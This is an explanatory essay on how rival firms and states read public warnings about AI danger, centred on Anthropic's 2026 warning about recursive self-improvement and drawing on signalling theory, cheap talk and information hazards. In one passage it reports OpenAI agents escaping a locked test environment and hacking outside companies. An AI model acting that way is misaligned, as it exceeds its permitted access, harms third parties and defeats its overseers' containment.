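# How rivals read public warnings about AI danger

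## What a public warning can tell a rival

A public warning about AI danger is a statement that AI could cause catastrophic harm, such as human extinction or the loss of human control over AI systems. Scientists, company executives and officials have issued such warnings since at least 2014. A rival here is a firm or state that competes with whoever gives the warning, or with the country it comes from. A warning can make rivals more careful, spur them on or leave them unmoved, depending on what they think it reveals about the technology and the sender.

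One warning from 2026 shows how much a rival can infer. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI systems. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors without human direction. This process, called recursive self-improvement, might increase the risk of humans losing control. They supported the warning with internal figures. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark conceded that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. They thought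 it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and said Anthropic expected to slow down too if the other leading developers verifiably did so.

Competitors could not inspect Anthropic's codebase, so they had to treat the publication as a signal, a statement or act from which others infer something they cannot observe directly. States constantly face this problem because they typically know little about one another's motives, abilities and intentions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* points out. A reading is what a rival infers from a warning, whether about the technology or about the sender's abilities or motives. Because anyone can easily issue a warning, rivals may give more weight to acts that an insincere sender would avoid. The political scientist Slantchev examines this kind of evidence in military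 crises.

### Five readings of the same text

The plainest reading of a public warning is that the technology is dangerous. Favaro and Clark gave as a specific reason that today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and that this fault could compound as models build their successors. A rational rival that believes this should look for the same fault in its own systems and spend more on safety. It need not stop development, because stopping alone would give up its position and remove only part of the danger, since another firm's uncontrolled system could still harm it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the same predicament, in which all the labs may be safer if they slow down together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. A rival that accepts the danger may therefore do best to seek a joint slowdown that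 each side can check.

A rival may also learn that the technology is powerful and within reach. According to Anthropic, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete reliably was doubling about every four months, and had gone from four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. In one experiment, the company gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety research. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 worth of computing, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Favaro and Clark also argued that most AI progress comes from scaling up, seeing what breaks and trying again, and depends largely on tools and resources. A firm or ministry still deciding whether to invest could read this almost as advice to buy computing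 power and put coding agents to work. Writers on risk use the term "attention hazard" for the chance that pointing out a danger will attract people who would pursue it.

A warning can also reveal the sender's own position. The 80% figure describes only Anthropic's engineers, and a competitor may conclude that Anthropic is ahead. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, that the productivity gains were probably real but that publicising them was a calculated way of impressing investors. How a rival should respond depends on how far behind it is. A close competitor would hurry, copy the methods and try to hire the people who know them, while one far behind might do better with a cheaper product. Another frontier lab can also check the claim against how much of its own code its models write, which outsiders cannot do.

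A more suspicious rival will ask who gains if everyone slows down. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before the June warning, at a valuation of $965 billion. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) recalled that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules for its own benefit, often against smaller competitors. Anthropic rejects the charge. A rival that believes the charge would discount the talk of danger, lobby against the proposed rules and keep building. States can reason the same way. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported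 that the Chinese commerce ministry saw this as a bid for technological hegemony. But a company can profit from a true warning, so a suspect motive gives a rival grounds for ignoring the sender's word without being evidence about whether the systems are safe.

Finally, a rival may conclude that the sender is about to slow down. It could then keep going and try to overtake, or prepare to slow down too. Favaro and Clark themselves noted that whoever continued while others paused could take the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applied the same logic to states. In June, however, a rival had little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down alone. Anthropic had offered to slow down only if others verifiably did, and in February it had dropped a commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Five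 days after the warning, it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Rivals can hold several of these readings at once. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, treats the June text as an expression of technical concern, a show of strength for investors and a suggestion that competitors slow down. It calls the release of the new models inconsistent with the appeal, although nobody had met Anthropic's condition for slowing down. It also says that Anthropic expected recursive self-improvement within two years, but Favaro and Clark gave no date in the June text. The paper mentions that Clark had put the chance at about 60% by the end of 2028 a month earlier, and it may have conflated the two statements.

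### Warnings, boasts, forecasts, demands and threats

A single text can combine a boast, a forecast, a policy demand and a warning, which is part of the difficulty. A boast is about the speaker's own abilities, and citing the share of code that Claude writes can be one. A forecast is about what will happen and when, like the June prediction that AI systems could handle tasks lasting weeks in 2027. A speaker makes a policy demand to get someone with authority to act, and warns a listener about a harm so that somebody can avoid it. The June text contains all four, although the policy part is closer to a wish than a demand.

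A threat and a warning can both take the form "if you do this, something bad will follow", but they differ in who causes the harm. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's analysis of coercion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises, the person making a threat indicates that they will cause the bad consequence if the other party goes ahead.

The economist Schelling (1980) added that a threat must involve some commitment, real or fake, and illustrated this with a small game in which Column moves first and Row second. If Column picks its first option, Row's best reply gives Column 2 and Row 1. Row would prefer that Column pick the second option, so it threatens to answer the first with a move that gives both players 0. Because that move would also hurt Row, the threat works only if Column believes Row has committed to it, in which case Column takes the second option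 and gets 1. If Row instead knew of a trap hidden behind the first option and told Column about it, that would be a warning, and Column would need to believe only that Row was honest and well informed.

People exploit the resemblance between warnings and threats. In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller describes a parent who does not want to go to the cinema and tells a child that going may leave no time for ice cream. This sounds like a remark about the schedule, which the parent controls. Governments could do something similar with AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider whether a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop the rival gaining a decisive advantage. A government that called a foreign AI project a danger to humanity would be giving a warning, but it would be making a threat if it hinted that the project's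 data centres might not survive.

The June text contains no threat, but Anthropic is not wholly separate from the danger, because it is developing the kind of system it warned about. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, compares threats with false warnings about "other sources of harm". The company offered its rivals something closer to a conditional promise. Schelling observed that nobody can enforce an agreement if violations are undetectable. Favaro and Clark had the same worry, and wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

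### The contest in which rivals hear warnings

Anthropic's main competitors at the frontier are OpenAI and Google. All three sell access to models that they keep on their own computers. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Many Americans believe the United States and China are in a race to develop AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI, wins. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips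 and chip-making equipment to China. Beijing therefore hears American warnings about AI while American policy is to hold China back, even when the person giving the warning has never mentioned chips.

The main warnings since 2014 include:

- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, on how machines much cleverer than people might escape human control.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asks all labs to pause training of models more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter later passes 30,000 signatures.
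- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- June 2026: Anthropic publishes its warning about recursive self-improvement.
- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies back a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international framework that could slow development.
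- September 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models.

### Four questions about the evidence

People have claimed both that warnings like these started a race and that rivals shrugged them off. Claims of either kind concern cause and effect, and four questions help in judging them:

1. Did the rival know of the warning?
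2. Did the rival read it in the way the claim supposes?
3. Did a decision change?
4. Would the rival have acted anyway?

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows why the last question matters. OpenAI very probably knew of Anthropic's June warning, since it published its own post on the subject within about a week. Later that summer it paused its model training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had to pause because its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Axios reported. Without his explanation, someone might conclude that the warning had slowed a competitor. OpenAI had also acknowledged on 2 June, two days before the warning appeared, that recursive self-improvement posed problems for governance.

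The Straits Times headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) was much stronger than what Favaro and Clark had written. The campaign group ControlAI objected in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that Favaro and Clark had asked only for the option of a pause. An official abroad who saw only the headlines would have reacted to a warning that Anthropic never gave.

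Researchers work mainly with public dismissals, memoirs, and emails and memos that become court exhibits. A public dismissal answers the first question, because it shows that the speaker had heard of the warning. It is weaker evidence on the second, because it records the reading that the speaker wants an audience to adopt, and it reveals little about decisions. Memoirs can describe private reasoning, but people write them years later, knowing how things turned out and with reputations to protect. The emails and memos are often the best evidence on the first three questions, since they carry dates and their writers were usually trying to get something done. But lawyers select them to win a case, and they surface only where somebody sues, so far more of them come from American companies than from Chinese ministries. None of these sources answers the fourth question directly. To answer it,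 a researcher has to compare what the rival did with what it had already planned, or with what similar firms and states did without the warning.

Governments are particularly hard to read because what they say in public can differ from what they do in private. A ministry may call a foreign warning self-serving, since agreeing would strengthen the case for restricting its own industry, and still order safety tests or a larger research budget. In 2026 the United States showed how wide this gap can be in its dealings with a domestic company, Anthropic. In February the defence secretary designated Anthropic a national security risk to the supply chain. In April the company withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release, citing the danger of proliferation. According to press reports that Fudan University cites, the National Security Agency, which belongs to the same department, was nonetheless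 using Mythos, and Anthropic had sent six engineers to help.

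## Why talk is discounted and costly acts are believed

A rival that cannot check a warning can still ask whether an insincere sender would have issued it too. If so, the rival learns little about the sender from the warning. Economists and political scientists built signalling theory around this question, mostly by studying job applicants and states in crisis. The theory helps explain why a company might ignore a competitor's alarming essay but take notice when the competitor gives up revenue.

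### Separating signals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. Applicants can claim anything, so the employer looks at their education. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. A unit of education costs 1 for a worker in the less productive group and 0.5 for a worker in the more productive group, counting effort as well as money. Education in this example does not make anyone better at the job.

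Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who buys *y*\* units keeps 2 − *y*\*, which is less than the basic wage of 1 whenever *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 whenever *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and each new hire confirms the employer's belief that educated workers produce more.

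A costly signal is an act that an insincere sender would find too expensive to imitate. A high cost is not enough if everyone faces the same one. Spence's "critical assumption" is that the act costs less for people who have the quality it is supposed to reveal. If education cost everyone the same, more and less productive workers would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

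The same limits apply to an AI developer that pauses its work to show that it believes its own warning. An opportunist could also pause for a week, and even a sincere firm might refuse to stop for good, so only a pause of intermediate length would tell them apart. The sincere firm must also lose less by pausing than an opportunist would, which is plausible if the sincere firm expects continued work to end in an accident. But a firm that has run short of chips loses little by pausing, whatever it believes.

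Separating workers by education can be wasteful, leaving both groups worse off even though nobody acts irrationally. If half the workers belong to each group and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With an education requirement of 1.5, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones are left with 1.25 after paying for their education. A sincere AI developer could be in a similar position if it had to give up income to convince others of something that a trusted firm could simply say.

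Spence was describing people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. But AI companies issue warnings repeatedly, so a rival can compare each warning with what the company did after the previous one.

Spence borrowed the distinction between signals and indices from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who introduced it in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile in a political science journal, Jervis's signals were easily made statements of intention, while his indices were evidence of future behaviour too burdensome or too integral to the actor to fake. Spence used "index" more narrowly, for traits people cannot change, such as age. In Jervis's terms, Anthropic's June 2026 text was a signal. The company's release of two new models five days later was closer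 to an index, because a company does not put its main products on sale just for appearances.

### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that does not directly affect the speaker's payoff, whether or not it is true. It can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who has private information and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible truths into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval contains the truth. They also showed that the receiver can do better from such messages when the two sides' preferences are more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

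A simple case of the model, adapted here to AI, shows how a conflict of interest makes the message less precise. Suppose the danger of a new system is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender knows the number, and a rival wants to set its level of caution equal to it. The sender wants the rival's caution to exceed the danger by *b*, perhaps because caution would slow the rival down. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the rival's caution and the level that side wants. If the rival believed exact figures, the sender would inflate them.

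A coarser report can still be believed. With *b* at 0.1, the sender can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The rival responds to "below" with caution of 0.15 and to "above" with caution of 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. A sender who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 would like caution of 0.4, which is halfway between these responses, so it has no preference between the two messages. If the danger is below 0.3, the sender prefers the lower response, and if it is above 0.3, the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. In general, the dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2*b*. It reaches zero when *b* is 0.25, and beyond that the rival learns nothing from the message.

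A competitor that profits from other firms' caution may be able to convey that a danger is serious, but not how serious it is. This conclusion assumes a single listener, whereas investors and regulators also hear most public warnings.

Talk also becomes more informative when a lie could damage something else the speaker values. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, the political scientist Robert Trager argues that a threat between states can cause a breach in relations that goes beyond the matter in dispute. A state that cares little about the dispute has reason to avoid that risk, so its rival can learn something even from a threat that is only words.

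Some statements are more credible than mere talk because others can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Anthropic's figures on how much code Claude writes fall between the two. Competitors could not verify the figures, but they were specific enough that a leak or lawsuit could contradict them, and a company preparing to sell shares risks legal penalties if it misleads investors.

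### How much a rival should update

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies the difference between talk and action. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of any real company.

A rival starts with a probability of 0.5 that a developer is sincere, meaning that it believes its own warnings. Otherwise the developer is an opportunist. Sincere developers warn with probability 0.8 and opportunists with probability 0.6, since warnings can bring attention and influence. After a warning, the probability that the developer is sincere is

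(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57.

Now suppose that sincere developers pause work with probability 0.4 and opportunists with probability 0.05. By the same calculation, the probability that a developer who pauses is sincere is 0.20 / 0.225, or about 0.89. Most sincere developers in this example never pause, but a pause is still strong evidence of sincerity because they are eight times as likely as opportunists to pause and only a third more likely to warn.

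The table adds two combinations, on the assumption that, within each type, warning makes a developer neither more nor less likely to pause.

| What the rival observes | Probability if sincere | Probability if opportunist | Belief that the developer is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| A pause | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| A warning and a pause | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| A warning but no pause | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

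A developer that warns of danger but keeps building ends up slightly less trusted than before, provided its rival expects sincere developers to pause fairly often. This is the reasoning behind a common charge of hypocrisy, that a company cannot mean what it says if it keeps building. But if pausing alone would only let someone else take the lead, sincere developers might pause as rarely as opportunists do, and the rival would learn nothing from a failure to pause.

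The rival's initial trust also matters. A hostile rival that puts the chance that the developer is sincere at 0.1 would raise it only to 0.13 after a warning and to 0.47 after a pause, so even a pause would leave it in doubt. A sincere developer can also be wrong, so a rival that believes the developer is sincere still has to decide whether the developer understands the danger.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

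There are several ways to make a statement harder to fake. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces one of them to Schelling, who proposed in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands. The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared this with a second method, sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, so they are penalised only if they back down. They sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, and cannot recover the money whatever they do next. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though tying hands carries a greater risk of war.

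A safety pledge constrains a company only if customers, staff or regulators would punish it for breaking the pledge. Anthropic dropped its pledge on safeguards in February 2026. The evidence that fear of punishment constrains states is mixed. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that fear of punishment by voters had been crucial in any of them.

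Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that Fearon's pair was incomplete. Quek asked when the sender pays, and whether the final bill depends on its keeping its word. The answers give four mechanisms:

| | Same cost whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on whether the sender follows through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid when the signal is sent | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
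| Paid later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender of a signal will bear in the future. A government that builds a nuclear base in an allied country pays for construction up front, then pays for guards, maintenance and specialised staff every year. Because the government may later stop paying, observers have a reason to discount the signal from the start.

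Reducible costs are costs that the sender has already incurred but can recover, at least partly, by doing what it said it would do. Someone who packs a suitcase before threatening to move out has wasted the effort only if they stay. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Such preparations would have made a war less costly to fight, and so made a threat to go to war more believable. The report was among the intelligence that reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he wrote a letter proposing a peaceful settlement.

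Quek tested the four mechanisms in experiments with 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The description gave X's signal one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

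| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and tightly tied hands made the threat more credible than when it carried no cost. With installment costs, credibility rose from 4.00 to 4.35, a difference that could be due to chance. For three of the mechanisms, a low cost was no better than none, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can expose a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs raised credibility with each increase in cost. If AI companies' rivals think the same way, a token sacrifice may gain a company nothing unless it can recover the cost by keeping its word.

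These numbers warrant caution. All four groups in the first column read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording evidently affected the answers, so comparing ratings across a row is safer than comparing them down a column. The participants were also members of the public judging imaginary countries, although Quek cites an earlier study in which a sample of elites responded to costly signals much as the public did.

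People also give some weight to cheap talk. In the experiment on sunk costs, 54% of those who read about a free threat found it credible. In Quek's earlier games, more resolved players were more likely to pay for a signal, but the players who received the threat were just as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid for one. Costly acts may therefore influence real audiences less than the theory implies.

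### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Quek's participants were judging a threat. A developer that warns of danger and offers to slow down if others do must instead persuade its rivals that it will not exploit their restraint. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states find this systematically harder than showing they are willing to fight. A state that makes a threat wants to seem at odds with its opponent, while one that offers reassurance wants their goals to seem compatible.

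A rising state's cooperation is a poor guide to its intentions, because it has good reason to cooperate while it is weak even if it means to exploit others later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. It had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have behaved the same way to avoid containment while its economy grew. A rising state's threats are a better guide, since a state that is willing to fight now will be more willing once it is stronger. A laboratory that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead also has reason to cooperate only until then, so its rivals have similar grounds for doubt. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar point about a leading state's promises, and adds that the state's intentions may change when its officials do.

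Reassurance also puts honest senders at a disadvantage. A state that publicly commits to a threat loses nothing by doing so if it intends to carry the threat out. But a peaceful state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to third parties, and a sincere AI developer that pauses loses ground to firms that have made no such commitment. Honest senders may therefore offer only small gestures, which dishonest ones can copy. Public promises make reassurances less credible than they make threats, because voters are more inclined to punish leaders for making concessions than for abandoning them. In experiments, audiences punished broken assurances less than empty threats, or not at all.

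The receiver may also be unsure what a cooperative act is about. States that make demands have reason to reveal what they care about most, but a state with hostile aims will try to hide them by cooperating on something minor. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown raises this difficulty for Chinese officials because it includes a request about chips.

Yoder's argument allows for reassurance, but only if the receiver thinks the two sides' goals might be compatible. A government that has already concluded that a foreign company aims to hold it back will be hard to persuade by any of these means.

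### When discounting is bias

People sometimes discount a proposal merely because an adversary made it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. *Relational Barriers* (Bland and Ross, 2008) defines it as a tendency to devalue concessions once they are offered, especially by an adversary. The paper classes it as a psychological barrier to agreement, distinct from the strategic barriers that arise when negotiators bluff or deceive each other.

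*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, by the psychologist Lee Ross (1995), describes a survey of Americans that Constance Stillinger, Ross and colleagues conducted during the Cold War. It tested a proposal by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to halve long-range nuclear weapons at once and eliminate the superpowers' nuclear arsenals over about fifteen years. The researchers presented the same terms to everyone, but told some respondents that the proposal came from Gorbachev, some that it came from President Reagan, and others that it came from unnamed strategy analysts. About 90% responded favourably when they were told it was Reagan's and 44% when they were told it was Gorbachev's, with the analysts' version in between.

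In another study, Stanford students compared two compromise plans for the university's investments in companies that did business in South Africa. They tended to think less of whichever plan they believed the university was about to adopt.

Part of this reaction may be sensible. An American who trusted Reagan to protect the country's interests had some reason to prefer a plan with his name on it, especially if they lacked the expertise to judge the terms. The 46-percentage-point gap therefore reflects both inference and prejudice, which the survey cannot separate.

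In the numerical example, bias may show up in when a rival estimates how likely an opportunist would be to pause. A strategic rival makes that estimate in advance and changes its mind when it sees a pause, while a biased rival sees the pause and then decides that an opportunist would have done the same. If the biased rival raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.4 after the event, its belief stays at 0.5, and no sacrifice can change that belief if the rival explains each one away like this.

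Bland and Ross describe a related habit they call naïve realism, in which each side in a conflict assumes that it sees matters as they are and that self-interest has distorted the other side's view. They also concluded from their experience of peacemaking in Northern Ireland and the Middle East that people stay closed to arguments if accepting them would bring intolerable uncertainty, threat or humiliation. A warning that a country should abandon a technology it considers essential to its security might well meet this resistance.

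The people who assess a rival do not all look at the same evidence. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo proposes in her "selective attention thesis" that personal biases and organisational interests influence which indicators observers find credible. The thesis predicts that a country's political leaders and its intelligence agencies will judge an adversary's intentions in different ways. Officials in one government could therefore interpret the same foreign warning differently, and a ministry's public reply might reflect only one of their interpretations.

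### Costly signals applied to AI

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET. They wanted to know how governments and companies could reveal their intentions credibly and avoid escalation by mistake. They adopted Quek's four mechanisms and gave examples of each:

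- **Tying hands:** public commitments to test AI models, unilateral policy statements and votes in international bodies.
- **Sunk costs:** licensing and registration requirements, or large investments in facilities for testing AI.
- **Installment costs:** continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs:** investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, and work on common standards.

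The examples vary in how well they meet Spence's condition. Interpretable models could help any developer find faults in its products, so an opportunist might pay for them too. Accounting for chips looks more promising, because a developer planning a secret training run would have more to lose from it than other developers would.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote case studies of military AI, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and companies' release of large language models. The last one discusses Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. They treated the delay as an installment cost, and as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that the launch of ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. Toner was on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, at the time. A rival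 could draw the same conclusion only if it knew that Claude had been ready for release, since a company loses little by withholding an unfinished product.

The report acknowledged limits to the method. Some signals are unintentional, and some are costly in ways the sender did not plan. For instance, the United States risked alienating partners that do not share its principles, and drawing charges of hypocrisy, by promoting democratic AI. Companies may also weigh costs differently from governments or from firms in other countries, and their interests can differ from those of their home state. An official abroad who treats an American company's pause as American policy could therefore misread both the company and the government. Officials may also misjudge a signal because they do not know enough about the technology.

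CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also lists tensions between transparency, privacy and security. These are a problem for a developer that wants to prove its warning true. The most persuasive evidence that a model is dangerous may be a detailed account of what it can do and how it gained those abilities. A competitor would need the same information to build such a model.

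## How a warning can advertise what it warns against

Even a warning with no technical detail can help a rival by showing where to look. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when merely drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data increases risk, even if they are already "known".

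Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and that its opponent's public worries help it find the ones that would best serve its aims. If a government concentrates on defending against viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better the government identifies its own worst weaknesses, the more useful its conclusions become to the adversary.

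An author can guard against a data hazard by leaving out the blueprint, but the attention hazard remains because nobody can warn of a danger without pointing to it. Bostrom accepted that this might apply to his own field, and that thinking about existential risk could do more harm than good. He wrote that one "likes to believe" such efforts reduce the danger on balance, but he did not try to measure the harm or the benefit.

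### What has to be true

The claim that a warning spurred a rival on in this way depends on four premises:

1. The rival had not noticed the option, or had not taken it seriously.
2. The warning made the option salient.
3. The rival was able to pursue it.
4. The rival would not soon have noticed it anyway.

A rival that already has a programme does not need alerting, though a warning might persuade it to spend more. To have an effect, the warning must also reach people who control money and staff and have the means to act on it. Even then, if the rival would have noticed the option two years later anyway, the warning only brings its programme forward by about two years.

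Rivals rarely record what first drew their attention to something. Two documents, from al-Qaeda and from the Soviet Union, come close.

### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. He considered these weapons as destructive as nuclear weapons and very difficult to defend against. Yet al-Qaeda had become aware of them, he wrote, only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how simply they could be made from easily available materials. The two men started a chemical and biological weapons programme the next month. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of the message, which was among the files on two computers that the journalist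 Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller claimed that the computers came from Atif's office.

This is unusually direct evidence that a warning caught an adversary's interest. Zawahiri was writing privately, just before the decision, to a colleague he had no obvious reason to mislead. He did not say which warnings he meant. One possible source is William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same quantity of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

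It is harder to believe that al-Qaeda had overlooked such weapons until then. Its formal structure, dating from the early 1990s, included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work on them to a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear programme may have led the group to biological weapons.

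These accounts are compatible with the memo if American warnings only helped al-Qaeda choose among weapons that could kill on a large scale, which it already wanted. That would still be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. But Aum Shinrikyo's attack had been news around the world, so al-Qaeda might well have made the same choice without the American warnings.

The programme achieved little with anthrax. Its initial budget was between $2,000 and $4,000. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, the Pakistani microbiologist al-Qaeda recruited, failed to obtain a strain that causes the disease, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, who had only a bachelor's degree, worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced the group to abandon it. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first thought, but al-Qaeda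 never carried out an anthrax attack.

The warnings that Zawahiri remembered made the work sound easier than it was. Even the American and Soviet state programmes, with large teams of specialists, ran into serious problems, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. Exaggerating how easily someone could cause a disaster may therefore attract an adversary to a project it cannot finish. This is a poor defence of exaggeration, because the next group to hear the warning may be more capable.

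### What Flerov inferred from silence

A rival can also learn from what stops being published. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short profile marking the anniversary of his birth. He wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb.

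The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes a letter Flerov sent to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, with pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. After Kurchatov failed to answer, Flerov wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of having abandoned the work. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw that letter.

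The silence was informative because physicists customarily published their work, and journals had already carried papers on fission. In the 1930s, the physicist Leo Szilard had found that British colleagues considered scientific secrecy entirely alien, as Physics Today (1976) recounts. He nevertheless urged physicists to keep fission research secret because he feared what others would do with it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Grace, which found that his efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success but probably contributed to later censorship. A precaution against the bomb may therefore have helped create the gap that Flerov noticed.

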